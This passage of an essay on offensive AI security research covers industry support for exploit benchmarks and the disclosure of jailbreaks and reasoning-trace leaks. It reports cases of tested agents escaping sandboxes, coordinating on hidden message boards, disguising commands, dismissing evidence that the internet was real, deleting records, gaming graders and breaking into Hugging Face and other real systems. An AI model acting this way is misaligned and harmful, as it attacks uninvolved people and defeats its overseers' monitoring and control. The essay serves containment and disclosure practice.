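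ExploitBench has fewer tasks but can cost as much. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, one full run of Mythos Preview cost about $36,428, against $3,075 for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own harness. Nobody necessarily paid the larger sum, since Lee and Brumley explain that their Mythos Preview costs are estimates and not billed rates. (The article also describes the reminders that the model received during this run as human hints, but the harness sent them automatically.)

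These figures are all prices and don't show who paid. ExploitGym acknowledges the companies for arranging access and helping to run experiments, but that doesn't mean model credits covered the cost.

A group with neither credits nor a large grant could still learn something useful by running GPT-5.5 on 100 randomly drawn ExploitGym tasks, for about $3,500. The model solved 13.4% of the full benchmark, and a sample of that size would place its success rate somewhere between roughly 7% and 20%. That is precise enough to distinguish GPT-5.5 from Opus 4.6, at 1.7%, but not from Mythos Preview, at 17.5%. The sample would also contain only about 21 Linux kernel tasks, of which GPT-5.5 might solve two or three. This would be a real loss, because Wang and colleagues regard kernel exploits as an especially important sign of advanced ability.

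More money would not have solved the access problem. Wang and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.5 test with OpenAI's default filters switched back on. The filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the agent used any tools. In the remaining runs, the agent completed an average of 4.4 requests and never got past initial exploration, so no run succeeded. A group that spent $31,000 through an ordinary account would have learned almost nothing about the model. Mythos Preview was unavailable at any price to groups that Anthropic had not chosen.

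### How support can influence a study

A developer can shape a comparison by making some models cheaper or easier to test than others, even if nobody asks for a favour. Anthropic made four of the nine models in ExploitBench and three of the seven in ExploitGym, and Mythos Preview was the only unreleased model in either. The headline comparison is therefore between a model that most people could not use and one that they could. It shows which developer led among the models tested, but not whether Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI or Google, which may have had stronger models that they did not offer. Researchers can guard against this influence by choosing their models before they ask for support, then reporting which companies declined.

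Researchers have a reason to stay on good terms with a company that can withdraw their access, especially if they will want its next model. Both studies contain some evidence against this worry. Wang and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had 7 successes to the older Opus 4.6's 15 and often gave up early, and that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel by 22 to 12. Lee and Brumley published a table in which three of Anthropic's four models never reached code execution. But readers can't tell from unflattering results which questions the researchers decided not to ask. Dependence on access also makes results harder to check, since Lee and Brumley could not rerun Mythos Preview themselves if a critic doubted a result.

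Rights to review a draft are harder to assess from outside. ExploitGym lists company employees as co-authors, and co-authors have ordinarily read a paper and agreed to it. The terms of ExploitBench's collaboration agreement are not public. Lee and Brumley state that no external party influenced the reported outcomes, but that does not establish what Anthropic was entitled to do. A developer can reasonably ask for a week or two to check a draft for confidential details. Researchers would have good reason to refuse support from a developer that required a right to approve the conclusions or to delay publication indefinitely.

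An AI developer's interest in the result is harder to predict than a drug company's. A drug company wants its product to work. An AI company may want a model to look powerful to customers, dangerous enough to justify restricting it, or safe enough to sell. Cheng and colleagues present Mythos Preview's scores as further evidence that writing exploits will soon require much less expertise, and they cite the model's skill at writing them as a main reason for its limited release. High scores both supported Anthropic's policy and advertised its model. Cheng and colleagues also describe Mythos Preview as "one of only two reported models able to frequently develop kernel exploits". That is true, but they don't mention that the other model, GPT-5.5, developed nearly twice as many.

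OpenAI could likewise be pleased with both of its results in ExploitGym. The 120 successes made GPT-5.5 look capable, and the zero successes with filters on made it look safe. But the filter test used ordinary prompts, so it reveals little about how well the filters would stop an attacker who tries to get around them. ExploitGym includes no matching test of Anthropic's filters. A company may gain from either a high or a low score, so readers can't correct for its interest by discounting every result, and have to look at who controlled each step instead.

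The case for accepting support is that outsiders could not otherwise measure the strongest models. Without Anthropic's help, the public evidence about Mythos Preview's exploit writing would have come mostly from Anthropic itself. Cheng and colleagues say that when Anthropic first announced the model, it found no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure the model's ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used both new benchmarks when it judged that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

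That argument justifies accepting credits and special access, and letting a company run its own unreleased model when there is no other way to test it. It doesn't justify giving one model extra instructions and reporting only its score with them. Leaving out the second judge is more understandable, because using it might have meant sending records of an unreleased Anthropic model to an OpenAI model. Even so, the academics could have read a sample of those records themselves.

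### In-kind support as a competing interest

Medical journals already treat free materials as support. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors to list all support for a manuscript on its disclosure form, which gives "provision of study materials" as an example alongside funding and sets no time limit on that item. The committee also asks authors to describe what part a sponsor played in designing the study, collecting and interpreting the data, writing the paper and deciding to submit it, or to state that it played none. Under those rules, a researcher would have to declare free use of a model even if the developer gave no money. Asking about data collection would probably also have revealed the mistake in ExploitBench's statement.

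AI research with donated model credits needs fuller disclosure than a trial with donated drugs. A developer that hosts a model can change it during a study, see the requests that researchers send and end their access, whereas a drug company can't change tablets it has already delivered to a hospital.

AI venues generally ask for less detail. The paper template for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has told authors to declare funding and competing interests, which it describes as financial activities. An author could honestly conclude that credits don't count. Lee and Brumley's preprint reproduces a conference's instructions for an appendix on open science. Authors are told to list their code, data and models and to explain anything they can't share. The instructions don't cover who supplied the models or who ran them. Authors can also post a preprint without answering anyone's questions,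 so they can't rely on a venue to prompt them.

### A model disclosure statement

Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) set a good example in *Abliterated, but Better*, a study of open-weight models altered to refuse less. They name the company that gave computing credits and the one that gave credits for one set of outside test runs, and say that their own firm, Superagent Technologies, paid the remaining costs. They warn that the sponsored runs are not independent replications. They also disclose that they are the firm's co-founders, name several of its backers and declare no relationship, apart from the credits, with the companies whose models they tested.

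A study that accepts help from a developer should add the value of the credits, who ran each model and what rights the developer had. The following statement does so for an invented study:

> Company A gave us credits worth $31,000 at list price and access to Model X without its outer filters. A university grant paid for all other model use. No company paid us for this work, and none of us works for a company whose models we tested, but one of us advises a firm that sells security training environments to AI companies, including Company A. We chose the models before we asked for support. Company B declined to take part. Company A's staff ran the unreleased Model Y on their own servers, using our code, because we had no access to it. We ran all the other models. Company A's staff agreed to send us the transcript of every run, including failed and interrupted ones, but we can't verify that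 they did. We reran every successful exploit ourselves. Model Y received one page of extra instructions, which we publish, and we report its score with and without them. Company A suggested twelve changes to the design. We adopted three and list them in the appendix. Company A had ten days to check our draft for confidential information, but had no right to change our conclusions or block publication. It could have withdrawn our access at any time but did not.

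## Containing the tests and reporting those that reach real systems

Researchers need an environment where a model can attack computers without reaching anyone else's. Several such environments failed in 2026, when models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked real organisations on the internet. An OpenAI agent doing ordinary research also broke into an Australian government website. Some victims learned of the attacks within days, and others only after months.

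### What containment requires

Offensive tests normally run in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where an agent can run commands. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the rules that outside testers must now follow when they run its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the sandbox should have no internet access and connect only to the model. Testers should check this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, while people watch and, ideally, a second sandbox surrounds the first.

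Outside researchers who test a hosted model can't disconnect completely from the internet, because they need it to reach the model. Only a lab that runs the model on its own machines can do so.

The prompt should list the permitted targets and actions. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the claim is false, the model may treat the real internet as part of the exercise, as happened in Anthropic's tests. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved within these limits, since agents that can't succeed that way tend to look for other routes.

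Monitoring has to happen during the run and should cover more than the model's written reasoning. After an intrusion by its model Mythos 5, Anthropic ran the record through monitors that read this reasoning. They missed the intrusion because the model kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block a command before it runs, did catch it.

Someone also needs the authority to stop a run, and a rule for when to use it. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The person who decides should be someone whose own work doesn't depend on the results. At a university, a member of the security office or of another research group could do this, and could also review the setup beforehand.

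Before the first run, the team should tell its institution's security staff what the test will do, when it will run and whom to call. At AISI, security staff noticed that a test had gone wrong, and the testers began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The team should give the same notice to the company that hosts the machines and to the model's developer, whose misuse monitoring the test may set off. If an outside firm builds the environment, both sides should put in writing who is responsible for closing the internet connection. Fictional targets need names that no real company uses. Internet standards reserve addresses ending in .test and .example for such purposes.

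### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In June and July 2026, OpenAI was running the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block attacks. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through a package server that could reach the internet.

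According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first signs appeared in May. During training, agents that lacked a file they needed began leaving notes for one another on the package server, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the server to get online. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation and its improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

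On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI took it offline the next day, reported the flaw to the server's maker, JFrog, on 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and found another way onto the internet. They collected Hugging Face users' credentials that were exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 production servers. They gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure, took some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

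Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July in a post that, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, reported an AI-powered data breach. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected agents attacking OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's service. When they called Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

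OpenAI therefore reported the intrusion quickly, within about a day of recognising it. But it recognised the intrusion a week late, through an alert about a separate attack on OpenAI itself. More seriously, the tests had continued after people at OpenAI saw agents get online in May and noticed an attack on the package server from an ExploitGym run in June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response. It explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not grasp the significance of the message board.

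OpenAI says in the same post that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI was testing the monitor on an incident the company already understood, and the June alert shows that people can receive a warning and let the run continue.

OpenAI's public account changed as it learned more. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described models going to extreme lengths to obtain test solutions but did not mention the message board or the warnings in May and June. It added updates on 28 and 29 July, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference and published the full report on 26 August. The later material shows how much the benchmark contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the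 incident were among those 198.

Many agents had already worked out how to generate the secret string they needed. They had read the ExploitGym paper, so they expected a grader to check for the intended flaw as well. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check for it, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

### What the outside investigation could establish

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They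 concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal answers. This corrects an important point in OpenAI's first statement.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated and whether the benchmark contributed. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice as gaps in the data became clear, and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. To check that the transcripts were reasonably complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

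The investigators took no payment, but disclose that they used roughly $400,000 of free model credits. They used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, because three people could not read them in six days. Agents running the same model had joined the attack, and the investigators acknowledge they could not rule out deception in its analysis. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained commands agents had disguised. All the cases they found were small tests, but more skilful disguises would have been harder to find.

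OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' post except the general scope and terms of the work. In return, the investigators put a statement at the top telling readers whether anything important was missing. They wrote that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing "that was important to our conclusions". One marked redaction concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model.

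Such a statement is useful because three named people would damage their reputations by signing a false one. But it covers only their conclusions, and the agreement excluded several subjects from them. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how far the intrusion went, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company investigated. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not run the internal model. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their work doesn't confirm it.

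The investigation therefore provides good evidence about what the agents did but almost none about what OpenAI's staff knew and when, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account for that. US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the company on 9 September that he was troubled by reports that it had restricted independent auditing of its agents' misbehaviour. The investigation's narrow scope partly supports his complaint, although OpenAI twice extended the visit and supplied more data when the investigators asked for it.

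### Anthropic's intrusions

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. All three took place in environments built by Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI companies. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

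In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In a second case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then took and used that company's credentials. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

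On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three victims, but it had not reached one of them by the time it published on 30 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions and might never have learned of them without Anthropic's search. Notifying them was therefore more valuable than OpenAI's notice to a company that had already found the intruder.

However, publishing so soon meant that Anthropic later had to correct and add to its July post. In that post, Anthropic argued that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew this argument in a later assessment, after finding that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real, and that making the evidence clearer barely changed the model's actions until the proof was unmistakable. Anthropic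 also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July post did not mention, and reported a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

An early report can safely give the facts that victims and defenders need, such as dates, systems and methods. Explanations of why a model acted as it did can wait, especially when they favour the company giving them.

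Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation by METR, on broader terms than OpenAI's. The investigation will last eight weeks, or longer if both sides agree. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, not taking part in a security test, and it lacked the safeguards that public models have. On 19 June 2026, after failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

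OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. The company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after discovering it. It emailed an address where members of the public report flaws, describing a "security vulnerability". Agency staff found the email in a daily check almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

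The email did say that an OpenAI model had read files on the server and that OpenAI had found no sign of access to patient records. It also offered evidence and a briefing. But OpenAI sent it through a channel for reporting flaws, which can wait for the daily sweep. The victim of an intrusion needs to find out immediately whether the intruder is still there and what it took. OpenAI should have phoned the agency's security team or gone through Australia's national cyber authorities, and the subject line should have said there had been a break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

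### How long each notice took

The table also includes AISI's own incident. All dates are in 2026.

| Case | Event | Discovery by the tester | Notice to the victim | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July; the victim already knew | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three intrusions (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one victim not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July |
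| Fourth intrusion (Anthropic) | January | August | Date not given | After 31 August |
| GitHub users (AISI) | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before publication | 4 August |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |

For Hugging Face and Anthropic's first three victims, most of the delay came before the tester knew anything had happened. Live monitoring would have helped them more than a faster reporting procedure. In the Medicare case, a faster procedure could have cut the delay by up to a month.

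### Isolation by default, and the objection to it

In October 2026, 420 scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Dan Boneh, signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They ask organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models to airgap them (disconnect them from the internet) by default. They also want an international body to set standards for safely giving models more access. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would record them and eventually make them public.

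The main objection to isolation is that it makes tests less realistic. Real attackers have the internet, so a model tested without it may look weaker than it is. AISI gave its agents open internet access for this reason. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

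Isolation would reduce the tests' realism less than the objection suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both meant to keep their sandboxes off the internet, so proper isolation would not have removed any realism they had planned for. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but testers can often copy those into the sandbox beforehand. Isolation would still limit some tests, for example by preventing a model from looking up an exploit published that morning. It would also rule out testing whether a model can deceive strangers, but researchers could hardly have justified trying that on a maintainer who never agreed to take part.

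AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer controls over what agents can reach, but it has not made isolation a blanket rule. Anthropic also allows exceptions to isolation, and decides with the outside tester whether the two of them could reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. Both policies are compatible with the letter, whose signatories ask for airgapping only as an initial default.

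The agent in the Medicare breach needed web access to research medical spending, so an airgap would not have helped. For agents like this, the signatories say only that developers must balance the actions they permit against how well they can predict the model's behaviour, and leave the details to the proposed international body.

Mandatory reporting would change more, because these disclosures were largely voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like OpenAI's. OpenAI has since set up its own disclosure framework. It published its first six reports under the framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) and four more in October. Two of the October reports concerned incidents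 that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months later, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

A law could require a company to notify the victim's security team directly within a set time of discovering a breach, though it can't make the company report a breach it hasn't found. Under a 72-hour limit, for example, Services Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 15 August at the latest.

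## Reporting findings to AI developers and software maintainers

Most findings from offensive research are less urgent than a break-in, whose victim needs a phone call the same day. Two kinds can be fixed: flaws in software, which researchers report to the maintainer, and weaknesses in a model's safeguards, which they report to the model's developer. Maintainers have dealt with reports from strangers for decades, but most AI developers still have no proper channel for reports of jailbreaks.

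### Software flaws that AI finds

A maintainer has to reproduce a flaw before repairing it. A useful report names the affected version, explains how an attacker could reach the faulty code and includes an input or script that triggers the problem. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green describes telling OpenAI about a weakness in its API, the interface through which other programs use its models. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the problem, and Green then sent his scripts, but too late. By August, other researchers had turned the same weakness into a serious attack.

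Reports based on an AI model's work need an extra check because the model may have exploited a different flaw from the one reported, as often happened in ExploitGym. A maintainer who fixes only the reported flaw could then leave the exploit working. The finder can test for this by applying a trial fix for the reported flaw and running the exploit again.

An input that crashes the program is often enough for a maintainer to locate the fault. A complete exploit shows how urgent the repair is, but it does more damage than the crashing input if it leaks. The finder can send the crashing input first, mention that an exploit exists, and supply it over an encrypted channel if the maintainer asks.

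The number of reports is a harder problem. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, gave the US Congress early counts in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). In summer 2024, an AI system found and repaired one flaw in the SQLite database. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley found 15 unknown flaws in open-source projects, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20. Claude Opus 4.6 later found a similar number in Firefox alone in two weeks. These results come from separate projects, so they don't add up to a total, but they show how much faster one team can now produce reports.

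The usual ninety-day deadline was not designed for so many reports at once. Suppose a project with one developer receives 100 valid reports on the same day, and each repair takes two working days. The repairs would take 200 working days, but the deadline allows about 64. When the deadline passed, 68 flaws would still be unfixed, and the finder would be free to publish them all.

Deadline extensions like those Anthropic allows would help. A finder could also rank the reports by severity, attach a tested repair to each and agree on staggered deadlines. Sending all the reports at once is safer than holding back the less serious ones, because anyone else with the same model might find those flaws too. Meserole expects maintainers to need AI for the repairs as well, though someone will still have to review what it writes.

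Waiting to publish details after a patch is released also protects users less than it used to, because the strongest models and criminal tools such as exploit_agent can develop an exploit from the patch itself. Withholding an exploit still slows attackers who lack such tools, but users also need to be told to install the patch on the day it is released.

Academic studies of attacking agents have added little to this load. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers that introduced AI agents for penetration testing. Only one paper reported a new vulnerability, which its authors had disclosed to the vendor. The sample excludes benchmarks and exploit generators, which may find more vulnerabilities. Happe and Cito also compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Four of them (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS) require or encourage coordinated disclosure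 when authors find a flaw, and all six reserve the right to reject papers over ethics.

### Where to report a jailbreak

Researchers have been less careful about telling AI developers about their findings. Nine of the same 54 papers described deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, and none of the nine reported informing the developer. Some researchers may have informed the developer without mentioning it in the paper.

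They may also have had nowhere to send a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue this from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, has reported jailbreaks himself. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for OpenAI and other developers before release. This gives Gleave first-hand evidence but also an interest in the outcome, because an organisation like his could do the independent grading that the essay calls for. However, he is also criticising companies whose cooperation FAR.AI needs.

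When the essay appeared in August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, through bounty programmes limited to those related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit their findings to the company, which graded them against criteria it did not disclose. Anthropic's terms barred participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its express consent. OpenAI's terms stated that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Neither company's terms made clear whether a participant could warn another developer whose models had the same weakness.

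Other developers offered less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme. Google pointed people to the feedback options in its products, which let users flag a bad response but not explain the method that produced it. SpaceXAI gave an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

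Good contacts with developers don't guarantee action. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for improving safeguards and don't promise to act.

### What the published policies answer

Confidentiality is useful because a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object to agreements with no end date, because the older practice in security was an embargo of a few months. During that time, people who found a flaw could still privately warn others affected by it.

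Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Even if Google is right, the effort required would explain why fixes are slow, but not why there is no channel that accepts a full report and confirms its arrival.

Anthropic has a separate programme, better suited to research on offensive capability, for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the programme covers only that model.

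It has also published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and partners in Project Glasswing, which partly addresses the complaint about unseen grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the US government had cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak. They want the same terms for other kinds of harm.

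The wording of the bounty terms is the essay's best evidence, because readers can check it. The essay's claim that developers understate severity is plausible, since a serious jailbreak embarrasses the company that grades it, but the essay doesn't compare companies' grades with independent ones. It also suggests that developers may leave reports unanswered because a written record could help someone sue them later. But an overworked safety team would also fail to reply, so Barton-Cooper's unanswered email doesn't show which explanation is right.

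### Proposed remedies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers for four changes that they could make now:

- Confidentiality agreements should cover prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They should also allow reports to governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them, ideally with an appeal to someone independent.
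- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly share data on jailbreaks and fixes with one another.

In the longer term, they want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at once, and help researchers publish after an embargo. It would also pay bounties from a fund that the developers contribute to, and publish figures on how long fixes take. It would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released an early version of such a system, FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's process but can't make developers respond.

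The proposal has two weak points. An organisation that held working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for thieves, so it would need better security than most non-profits have. It would also depend on money from the companies whose failures it graded. Fixed contributions, set in advance and unrelated to the grades, would reduce this conflict of interest.

Researchers can protect their position without waiting for any of this, by reading a bounty's terms before submitting and warning other affected developers before signing anything that might prevent it. Riegler and colleagues found that an AI grader can mistake harmless replies for successful jailbreaks. Researchers should therefore also read the outputs themselves, because a few false reports give a developer an excuse to ignore later reports.

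### The reasoning-traces case

Many models write out long reasoning before they answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide most of this text from customers, partly because competitors could use it for distillation (training one model on another's output). A distilled model can learn a skill such as exploit writing without the original's safeguards. The companies encrypt the hidden text and send it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request so the model can continue its reasoning.

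Green had noticed that this encrypted text was not tied to the account that had produced it, and he told OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the problem. Anthropic saw no security implications, though it considered adding a warning to its documentation. Green took these replies as permission to publish, and did so on 29 May 2026.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that in early July an ordinary customer could recover the hidden reasoning of models from three model providers. The researchers gave full technical details to the providers, and to Microsoft and Hugging Face, before posting the paper on 10 August. All three providers acknowledged the report. By August, their countermeasures had stopped the attack, and the paper's main results could no longer be reproduced.

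The model providers probably had less than six weeks between the report and publication. That was enough because they run the models on their own servers, so one change protects every customer at once. Software maintainers have to wait for users to install a patch.

The reactions in May and August differed in large part because of the evidence presented. Green admitted that he couldn't get the models to reveal anything important, and he called Anthropic's reply reasonable. Panfilov and colleagues showed actual harm by decoding 315,320 blocks of reasoning from session logs that developers had put online. They found 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and 367 pieces of personal information. Green had urged the companies in May to fix the encryption anyway, before anyone found a use for the weakness, which would have prevented the August attack.

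The companies' changes could not undo earlier leaks. Anyone who decoded a password from a public log can use it until its owner replaces it. The researchers therefore also gave the dataset platforms their preliminary findings and deleted the secrets after counting them.

*Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Xint soon got around OpenAI's first countermeasures. In August, they confirmed that the original attack no longer worked on OpenAI's models, then found another way to obtain the hidden text. OpenAI fixed this on 23 October and paid a $6,000 bounty, and Xint published three days later. The fix came 53 to 83 days after the discovery, depending on when in August Xint made it. In this case, a paid report to OpenAI was followed by open publication, unlike reports under its weapons bounty.

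OpenAI later tested how often attackers could extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was still unreleased in early August, so its higher rate suggests that blocking the published attack had not solved the wider problem.

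Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, reports early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. That figure covers distillation in general, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic fixed this weakness. The researchers' account appears to be the only source for Google's response.

### Checking results after the fix

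A report that leads to a fix can prevent other researchers from repeating the original experiment. Since August, they have been able to test whether the fix works, as Xint did for OpenAI, but not whether the original attack performed as well as the paper reports.

This matters little for the basic finding, because three companies acknowledged the report and changed their systems, and Xint later recovered similar reasoning from an OpenAI model by a different route. It matters more for the accuracy of the recovered text, because Panfilov and colleagues never had the original reasoning to compare it with. Instead, for 120 programming problems per model, they compared the text's length with the amount of reasoning that each provider had reported. Beurer-Kellner, a co-author who summarised the work for the security firm Snyk, writes that the median ratio was 1.00 for each provider and that 82%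 to 89% of the texts came within 5% of the original length. Such a close match makes it unlikely that the texts were largely invented, but a changed word or number could still have gone unnoticed.

The paper's less certain claims are the most affected. The researchers found cases in which the summary shown to customers misrepresented the model's reasoning. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 stated the correct answer to a mathematics problem before attempting to solve it, while the summary described an orderly solution. They also found that a short piece of Claude's reasoning made the Chinese model Kimi K3 write more like Claude, which could be a sign of distillation. To measure how common bad summaries are, or to test the comparison with Kimi K3 on new examples, researchers would need more hidden reasoning, which they can no longer get this way.

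If the providers still have the keys, they could settle whether the published text is accurate by decrypting the original blocks and comparing the two. Researchers could ask for that comparison when they report a weakness, and publish the providers' answer or refusal.

The researchers can also prepare for the fix before it arrives. Another group could repeat the main experiment under embargo, either before the developer receives the report or while it is working on the fix. The researchers should keep dated records of every request and response, including failures, and give a copy to someone outside the team. They were right to delete stolen passwords, even though this prevents a recount, but the reason for deleting them doesn't apply to their tests on mathematics and programming problems. They should not delay the report until all the results have been checked, because customers would remain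 exposed in the meantime.

### Findings that affect several developers

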